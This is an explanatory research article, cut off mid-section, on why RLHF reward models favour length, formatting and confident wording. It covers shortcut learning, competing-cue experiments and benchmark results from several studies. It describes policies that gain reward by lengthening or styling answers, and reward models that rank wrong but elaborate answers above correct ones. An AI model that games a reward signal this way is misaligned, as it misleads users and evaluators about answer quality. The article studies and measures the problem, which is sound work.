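# Why reward models favour length and style: which notion of simplicity or availability predicts the proxy

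## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for two cues to compete?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Companies that build language models fit the reward model to human judgements, then use its scores to train a second model, which writes answers for users, or to filter that model's answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

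Many reward models are known to give credit for length, for headings and bullet points, or for a confident tone, beyond what the content warrants. In the training data, people prefer the longer answer somewhat more often, so a network can fit part of the human judgements by scoring either length or content. Something besides the judgements may then influence which cue the network relies on. A common explanation is that length is "simpler" or "more available" than content, but those words have several meanings, which don't always predict the same cue.

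### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator usually reads the two responses side by side and marks a point on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Developers commonly keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength. Some pairs involve no annotator. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical forums to determine the preferred response, and RLCD generates both responses automatically, with hidden instructions that make one of them worse.

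A preference label records which of two responses was chosen but not why, and both responses may be wrong. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the book, Lambert gives an example pair for a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains it. The rejected one mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is all basically physics. The label is clearly right, but the chosen response is also longer (23 words against 19) and more formal, and nothing in the pair shows which of these differences led to the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data at scale, criticizes preference data in general for leaving out the difference that drove the choice, which makes it unclear what a reward model learns from the data.

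To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a score, r. They fit the scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing p as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

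P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

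A pair that the model ranks correctly with a reward gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, compared with 2.13 if the same gap is in the wrong direction. Lambert notes that developers typically make a single pass through the data because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

The formula has no term for quality, so any property of a response that helps to predict the label (a cue) will lower the loss. The formula also fixes only the differences between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. The gradient from each pair is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(gap), so it shrinks as the gap grows, and at a gap of 3 it is about a twentieth of its maximum. If one cue lets the network rank a pair correctly by a wide margin early in training, the network will therefore learn little about a second cue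 from that pair.

### What happens to the score

The language model that learns from the scores is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximises

average r(prompt, response) − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model and β sets the price of moving. A cheaper method, best-of-n, leaves the policy alone. It samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

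Both methods search for high-scoring responses and favour whatever raises the score, including the reward model's mistakes. The penalty limits how far the search can go, but Eisenstein and colleagues stress that it does not correct those mistakes. The search also produces responses unlike those in the training pairs. Cues that appeared together in the training data can appear separately in these responses, so it matters a good deal which cue the reward model was using.

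### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

Machine-learning researchers call this situation shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain fully connected network learned to use position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved.

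Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data held back from training. This test cannot expose a shortcut, because the held-back data contain the same coincidence as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues report that experimenters were misled in the same way by rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls but were smelling the paint.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the idea to reward models. If most of the chosen responses in the training data happen to agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score responses by whether they agree, and it will then misrank a pair in which the better response disagrees.

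Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models can be almost equally accurate on preference data and still disagree about which response is best. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference labels, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out pairs from two preference datasets, the standard deviation in accuracy across the 25 models was only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be near-ties, since 16 responses to one prompt can be very similar. All the models, however, gave high scores to certain verbose replies that failed to answer the question. If training chose at random among rules that fit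 equally well, the models should make different mistakes, so the shared ones point to a common cause, either in the labels or in the way such networks learn.

### The competing-cue design

To find out which cue a model has adopted, we need examples on which the cues disagree. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses a target cue, which determines the correct label by definition, and a spurious cue, here called the proxy, which accompanies the target in training. Each cue is either present or absent, so there are four kinds of example.

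| Kind of example | Correct label | Output of a proxy-only rule | Output of a target-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules give the same outputs in the top two rows, so a training set made up only of such examples can't show which rule is right, however large it is, and neither can a perfect score on more of them. Only the bottom two rows separate the rules. A careful test uses both, because a model may combine the cues. For example, a model that answers 1 only when both proxy and target are present will get every proxy-only example right and every target-only example wrong.

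The experimenter can also vary the number of proxy-only examples in training to see how many it takes to change the outcome. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of these examples from zero to half of the training set. Cruz, Pona and colleagues used the same four cells for reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). In one task, a small language model earns reward for positive text if the prompt opens with a rating above six out of ten, and for negative text otherwise. The proxy is the word "review" in front of the rating.

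More than two cues can compete at once. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on objects whose colour, shape and size all indicated the same class. They then tested the classifiers on objects whose colour, shape and size each indicated a different class, so the predicted class showed which cue the classifier had used.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that could decide which cue a model relies on. Predictivity is how often a cue, used alone, gives the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the cue, apart from its predictivity. In the training set of Scimeca and colleagues, every cue has a predictivity of 100 percent, so a consistent preference for one of them has to come from something like availability. Availability is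 harder to measure, and there are several rival proposals for how to do it.

### Five pairs

For reward models, the proxy is length or style and the target is quality. Because a preference pair is a comparison, what matters is which response has more of each. If one response is longer but worse, the other is shorter but better, so the pair contains both of the revealing cells, one in each response.

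Suppose an all-knowing judge scored quality from 1 to 5 in these invented pairs. The first four pairs are for training and the fifth is for testing.

| Pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Length gap (hundreds of words) | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 words, quality 4 | 100 words, quality 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 words, quality 3 | 100 words, quality 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 words, quality 5 | 100 words, quality 2 | 3 | 3 |
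| 4 | 300 words, quality 4 | 200 words, quality 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (test) | 100 words, quality 5 | 400 words, quality 2 | −3 | 3 |

A length-only rule scores a response by its length in hundreds of words, and a quality-only rule scores it by its mark. Both rank all four training pairs correctly and have an average loss of 0.20. On the fifth pair, the quality rule gives the short answer a 95 percent chance of winning, while the length rule gives it 5 percent.

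Every mixture of the two also ties, because scoring a response as w × length + (1 − w) × quality gives a training loss of 0.20 for any value of w. On the fifth pair, the gap in favour of the short answer is 3 − 6w, so w can be calculated exactly from that gap.

Moving the fifth pair into training lowers the quality rule's average loss to 0.17 and raises the length rule's to 0.77, so the training data now clearly favour the quality rule. If an annotator had mistakenly marked the long answer as better, the same pair would have favoured the length rule just as clearly.

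### How the natural case differs

Real preference data contain many revealing pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response carries the winning label in 55.7 percent of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6 percent in Stack and 63.1 percent in RLCD, so a length-only rule gets more than a third of the labels wrong in each dataset. Unlike a network that has seen only the top two rows of the table, reward models are trained on plenty of evidence against the length rule, and any account of length bias has to explain why that evidence doesn't remove the bias.

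Part of the answer may be noise in human judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons, though the sample was small and the judgments were a matter of personal taste. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators who worked without help from language models matched the project's verified human labels 76 to 81 percent of the time.

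Random label errors at that rate are concentrated in the pairs that should teach a model to ignore length. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 70 percent of pairs, and a quarter of all labels are wrong at random. The longer response is then preferred in 60 percent of pairs, close to the measured figures. Quality now predicts 75 percent of the labels and length predicts 60 percent, so quality's lead is 15 points, down from 30 without errors. Where the shorter response is preferred, 44 percent of the labels are wrong, against 12.5 percent where the longer one is. Real errors need not be random, since annotators may themselves prefer long answers.

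In a laboratory, the experimenter defines the target and can sort every example into its cell of the design, but no one can do that when the target is quality. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course describes preferences as drifting during labelling, depending on framing and having many dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one number. Researchers who want to know whether a short answer was really better need another judge, which may also favour length.

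Several proxies can also overlap. *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a method for finding shortcuts during training, lists length, formatting patterns, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases. An answer with headings and bullet points tends to be long, so a reward model that seems to respond to length could be responding to lists. Lovering and colleagues assume one target feature and one spurious feature, but acknowledge that in practice there may be many spurious features.

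The boundary between proxy and target is also blurred. Ye and colleagues divide a response's features into spurious and generalisable sets, and hold that the ideal reward depends only on the generalisable set. Length does not fit cleanly into either set. Singhal and colleagues allow that it may be legitimate to reward length, since a longer answer can be more informative. A proof with its middle steps missing, for example, is both shorter and worse. A reward model that ignored length might therefore predict preferences less well than one that gave it some weight. Hermann and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their synthetic data, where some use of the weaker cue is statistically optimal. They calculate a model's excess reliance on that cue by subtracting the best possible classifier's reliance from the model's own. Excess reliance on length is much harder to calculate for a reward model,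 because nobody knows how much weight the best possible judge would give to length.

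## How strongly do reward models favour length, formatting and confident tone?

Researchers measure these biases indirectly. The simplest method is to correlate a reward model's scores with answer length. A more careful method is to edit one property of an answer, such as bold type, and record whether the score rises. Researchers can also give a wrong answer a more attractive style than a correct one and count how often the wrong answer scores higher. The results vary widely between reward models, and some recent models even give padded answers lower scores.

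### Length in early open reward models

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, scored them, and calculated the correlation between score and length within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 for a reward model trained on WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. A correlation of 0.72 means length alone accounts for about half of the variation in score among answers to one prompt (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The WebGPT model, which had the highest correlation, was also the least accurate of the three, ranking 61.5 percent of held-out pairs correctly, against 70 percent for Stack and 80 percent for RLCD.

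These correlations don't prove that the models rewarded padding, because a longer answer may also contain more. Singhal and colleagues therefore looked at what a policy gains from such a reward model. They trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the extra reward came from something other than length, they calculated a "non-length reward gain":

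1. Sort the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the average reward before training from the average reward after it.
3. Average these differences, giving more weight to buckets that hold more answers.
4. Divide the result by the total rise in average reward.

Suppose short answers always score 1 and long answers always score 2, both before and after training. A policy that goes from 20 percent long answers to 80 percent raises its average reward from 1.2 to 1.8. The average reward within each length bucket stays the same, so the non-length gain is zero.

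On WebGPT, only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.82, or 2 percent, was unrelated to length. The non-length share was 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer. The WebGPT and Stack figures are shaky because answers from before and after training rarely fell into the same length bucket. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the calculation with a stronger penalty for drift, the non-length shares were 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

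They then threw the learned reward model away and trained policies on length alone, with the reward

1 − |length / L − 1|,

which peaks when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's language models, compared each policy's answers with those of the model from which training had started. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won, with its average answer length in brackets.

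| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58 (230 tokens) | 58 (257) | 63 (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56 (118) | 59 (252) | 64 (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48 (141) | 57 (249) | 52 (117) |

Even if the simulated annotators favour long answers, that can't fully explain the length-only policy's improvement over the starting model. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length-only policy did, but hardly improved on the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty made the difference by forcing the policy to lengthen its answers with description rather than repetitive filler, which would have moved it far from its starting point. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent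 on RLCD.

The learned reward models may have measured more than length, but the experiment shows that anything else they had learned made almost no difference to how the simulated annotators rated the resulting policies.

### Length in recent reward models

Those results describe reward models from 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model. The other four are recent models built on Llama or Qwen, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

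One experiment used three solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. The first was correct and concise, averaging 171 words. The second was incorrect and about as long, at 184 words. The third was a verbose version of the correct solution, which a Llama model had expanded to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the concise and verbose solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

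| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect (%) | Verbose correct beats incorrect (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the solutions were about equally long, and it favoured the longer one 84 percent of the time when they were not. The four newer models favour the shorter solution. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. Alternatively, the padding may have made the solutions worse to read, which would justify ranking a verbose solution below a concise one but hardly below a wrong one.

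Fein and colleagues also calculated the same kind of correlation as Singhal and colleagues, but with 64 answers to each prompt instead of eight. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation between score and length was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. On GSM8K it was 0.30 for DeBERTa and within 0.03 of zero for the rest. All are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 reported in 2023. Better reward models can't be the only cause, because even DeBERTa, an old model with an obvious length bias, reached only 0.17 on AlpacaEval. The choice of prompts and answers clearly matters too.

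The size of the correlation also depends on how it is calculated. When Fein and colleagues pooled the AlpacaEval answers to all prompts, the average size was 0.32, compared with 0.10 when they compared only answers to the same prompt. Pooling mixes in differences between prompts. Some prompts may call for long answers and also attract high scores, but this doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt wins. The smaller figure is therefore the relevant one for choosing between answers.

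The length bias can change direction even within one model. Skywork-Llama-8B gives lower scores to the padded maths solutions, but its scores rise slightly with length on AlpacaEval. A single number for a reward model's length bias therefore means little unless the reader also knows the task and what kind of text makes up the extra length.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured formatting biases by taking answers that contained a particular feature and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each of six features. A model with no bias would prefer the original in about half of the pairs. The table shows how often the original won, counting a tie as half a win.

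| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

FsfairX is a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. ArmoRM combines scores for several attributes of an answer, and OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove certain other biases. Zephyr is a chat model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's output probabilities imply a score for each answer. GPT-4 Turbo is a general language model used as a judge.

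With 200 pairs, chance moves a win rate by about 3.5 points in either direction, so ArmoRM's 50.5 percent for lists and 55 percent for emojis could reflect no preference. Most of the other figures are too far from 50 percent to put down to chance. All three dedicated reward models favour bold type, but they disagree about links, and FsfairX and OffsetBias mark emojis down. Only GPT-4 Turbo favours every feature in the table. Zephyr usually prefers the answer without bold type.

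A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. The two answers in each pair are otherwise identical, so a reward model that gives bold type only a tiny bonus could still score the bold answer higher 98 percent of the time. These pairs can't show whether the bonus is large enough to outweigh a factual error.

Zhang and colleagues also found that very little data is enough to create a formatting bias. They removed responses containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset of up to 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on the remainder preferred bold type in 57.5 percent of test pairs and lists in 51 percent. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected response was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.35 percent of the data, the win rate for bold type rose to 66 percent, and at 0.7 percent (about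 500 pairs at most) it reached 88 percent. An even smaller addition, 0.14 percent, raised the win rate for lists to 71.5 percent.

In this experiment, only formatting could explain the labels on the added pairs, and no other pair in the training set contradicted them. This made the cue easier to learn than in ordinary data, where formatting is mixed with content and sometimes appears in the rejected answer. The result is good evidence that reward models learn a clean cue quickly, but weaker evidence about how much bias ordinary data will produce.

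The bias also grows in the policy during training. Zhang and colleagues used four of these reward models to train a Llama 3 chat model that already produced a lot of bold type and lists. The chat model produced more of both after training with any of the four, including the one whose training data contained neither. In another comparison, which started from a model that used less formatting, methods that kept sampling and scoring new answers during training increased formatting more than a single round of training on a fixed set of answers did.

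Reward models can also favour the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model relative to nine others, then correlated this measure with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis did not hold quality fixed, so part of this preference may be legitimate if that model's typical phrasing tends to accompany good answers.

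### Confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two identical copies of existing responses and added a confidence score out of 10 to the end of each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Every reward model they tested tended to favour the copy with the high score, although the strength of the preference varied. This happened whether the original dataset marked the response as better or worse. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than before.

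The reward models were given a prompt explaining the confidence scale, which may have drawn attention to the number. Without the prompt, the effect was smaller but still present. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores, so the models are unlikely to have learned this preference from similar examples. The preference may come from confident wording in the training pairs, or from what the underlying language model learned before it was trained as a reward model.

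Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score answers that express doubt in words. On questions from four datasets, they compared a plain statement of the answer with one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can answer the question should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

The models did not follow this order. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models preferred the plain one overall. The hedged version won between 1 and 39 percent of the time across models and datasets. The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a dataset of factual questions, where the hedged version won 63 percent of the time. Hedging a correct answer also reduced how often it beat a plain wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4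 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time.

A preference for length can't explain this, because the hedge makes an answer seven words longer. The preference for plain answers also doesn't seem to reflect the models' own certainty. If it did, it would be weaker on questions they get wrong. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one 99.8 percent of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.7 percent of the time when it had not. The AllenAI model is again an exception on PlausibleQA, where the corresponding figures were 84.6 and 23.5 percent.

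The same variation appeared when Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. They checked whether a reward model gave its highest score to a more confident label on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B but zero for DeBERTa.

"Confident tone" probably covers more than one cue. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the response with an affirmative tone scored higher in only 28.5 percent of pairs with ArmoRM and 30.5 percent with OffsetBias. A reward model may therefore penalise doubt without rewarding every expression of assurance.

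### When the wrong answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a style cue outweighing an error. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

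RM-Bench repeats this kind of comparison on a large scale, using a competing-cue design with correctness as the target. It contains correct and incorrect responses, most of them written by GPT-4o, to prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. GPT-4o also produced three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. RM-Bench pairs each correct version with each incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the Hard split.

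In 2024, the model with the best overall score got 89.0 percent of the Easy pairs right but only 46.6 percent of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Some newly trained models still do no better. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on a Skywork preference dataset from 2024. Over five runs with different random seeds, its accuracy on the Hard split averaged 42.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Other models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 86.5 percent on the Hard split for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 26 million curated pairs, and 93.5 percent for a version that also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

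| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Substance, s | Style, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, first version (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Wang and colleagues) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
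| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B with reversed pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from a simple model. In this model, the correct response's lead in score varies from pair to pair along a bell curve with an average of s and a standard deviation of 1, and the more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus b to whichever response has it. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, the expected accuracy is Φ(s) on the Normal split, Φ(s + b) on the Easy split and Φ(s − b) on the Hard split. After applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy, the Normal value gives s, and half the difference between the Easy and Hard values gives b. Accuracy on the Hard split drops below 50 percent when b is greater than s.

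These estimates suggest that a low Hard score comes from both a bonus for style and a weak ability to detect errors. The style bonus is 0.7 for the 2024 Skywork model and 0.2 for the best model from the later series, but the two differ even more in how well they detect errors. INF-ORM, a much larger model, has about the same style bonus as the 2024 model and does better on the Hard split only because it is better at recognising the correct answer. When a reward model can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even a modest style bonus will decide many comparisons. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model with separate outputs for correctness and verbosity. On maths and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

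The top-scoring Skywork model picks the correct response in more than nine out of ten cases even after both responses have been rewritten and the wrong one has the more elaborate style. This is strong evidence that reward models can judge more than surface features. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model, even does better when the correct response has the plainer style. But a high score on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee that a model is neutral about length and style. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 86.5 percent on the Hard split lost 7.5 points on GSM8K when Fein and colleagues padded the correct solutions.

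Some preference for the elaborate response may also be reasonable. In the general-knowledge part of RM-Bench, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones between 350 and 490. A Hard pair can therefore set one correct sentence against several informative paragraphs that contain a mistake, and some readers would find the paragraphs more useful. The preference is harder to justify in maths, where the concise responses are about 320 tokens long and the elaborate response reaches the wrong answer. But the 2024 Skywork model scored the correct response higher in only 28.4 percent of the Hard maths pairs.

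## How much of the preference comes from the human labels?

A reward model that favours long or heavily formatted answers may only be reproducing what people chose. This seems largely true for lists and similar structure, since people and reward models agree closely on them. It is less true of length. People often choose the longer of two ordinary answers but tend to prefer a short answer to a wordier version of it, and many reward models do not.

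### What the labels would justify

The longer response wins in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, but only the WebGPT figure comes directly from human judges. The RLCD figure mostly shows that the deliberately unhelpful responses were shorter.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports similar counts for other cues in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data. When only one response in a pair was structured, for example as a list, it was labelled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

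These percentages determine how large a bonus each cue deserves if it is the only thing a reward model can detect. Suppose the model adds a bonus m to whichever response has the cue, and a share p of the labels favour that response. The average loss is

−p × log sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−m),

which is lowest when sigmoid(m) = p, or m = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Data and cue | Labels favouring the cue (%) | Best bonus | Average loss with that bonus |
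|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, longer | 55.7 | 0.23 | 0.687 |
| Stack, longer | 59.6 | 0.39 | 0.675 |
| RLCD, longer | 63.1 | 0.54 | 0.658 |
| Skywork, structured | 65.5 | 0.64 | 0.644 |
| Skywork, jargon | 54.4 | 0.18 | 0.689 |

A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the best use of length on WebGPT lowers the loss by less than 1 percent. A length bonus of 2 would raise it to 1.01, which is much worse than having no opinion. Training on these labels should therefore push a large length bonus back down. (A more refined rule would give a bigger bonus for a bigger difference in length, but the average would still be small.)

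A reward model that gives length only the weight the labels justify can still look strongly biased in some tests. As with bold type, it could score the longer of two otherwise identical responses higher every time. A policy optimized for high scores will also get the length bonus every time, although people chose the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one.

### Excess reliance

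A reward model's excess reliance on a cue is the bonus it gives that cue minus the bonus that best fits the same data. If length were the only cue, the best-fitting bonus for WebGPT would be 0.23, so a model that learned to add 0.8 for the longer response would have an excess of 0.57. Bradley–Terry scores can be subtracted this way because they have a fixed unit, in which a gap of m means odds of e^m to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

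Some striking examples of bias look modest by this standard. In RM-Bench, adding a clause to a wrong sentence about Schrödinger's cat raised the reward model's score by 0.19, which is less than the WebGPT labels would justify for a longer answer. The comparison is loose because that model was trained on other data, but its more serious fault was surely that the factual error had lowered the score by only 0.01.

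Length is never the only cue, and the baseline changes once others are included. Suppose again that the longer response is truly better in 70 percent of pairs and that a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so the label favours the longer response 60 percent of the time. The best bonuses then depend on what the predictor can detect:

- If it detects only length, it should give the longer response ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.
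- If it can always tell which response is better, it should give that response ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and give length nothing.
- If it recognises the better response only 80 percent of the time, it should give 0.56 to the response that seems better and 0.30 to the longer one.

A reward model that judges quality badly therefore has a sound statistical reason to reward length. Its whole length bonus of 0.30 is excess compared with a perfect judge of quality, but none of it is excess compared with the best the model could do given what it can detect. To measure excess reliance, researchers must first decide how much of a response's quality a predictor should be able to recognise.

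Correlated cues also affect the other figures. Structured answers tend to be long, so part of the 65.5 percent for structure may be due to length or to better-organised content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that natural pairs cannot separate length from content, because the two usually change together. They recommend constructing pairs with the same content at different lengths, or different content at the same length.

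A cue can also predict the labels without influencing the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) showed this in *UNMASK* with text classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They looked for surface patterns that predicted a label, such as the word "never", which is associated with contradiction. They then edited each pattern out of some examples while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns, a classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine and one built on RoBERTa relied on six, although both had learned from the same labels. In a similar test on sentiment classification, none of the patterns mattered. Counting cues in preference data therefore shows only which cues a reward model could have learned, and finding out which ones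 it did learn requires testing the model itself.

### People and reward models on the same rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran such tests and asked people to judge the same pairs. They studied length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them) and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate the chosen property, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. Each pair consisted of these two rewritten versions, so that both would contain any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. Paid participants judged four of the properties, and the researchers judged vagueness, which often required specialist knowledge.

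Four reward models trained on the Skywork data, the largest with 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a model's skew as the share of pairs in which it scores the exaggerated version higher, and its miscalibration as the share in which its preference differs from the human majority's.

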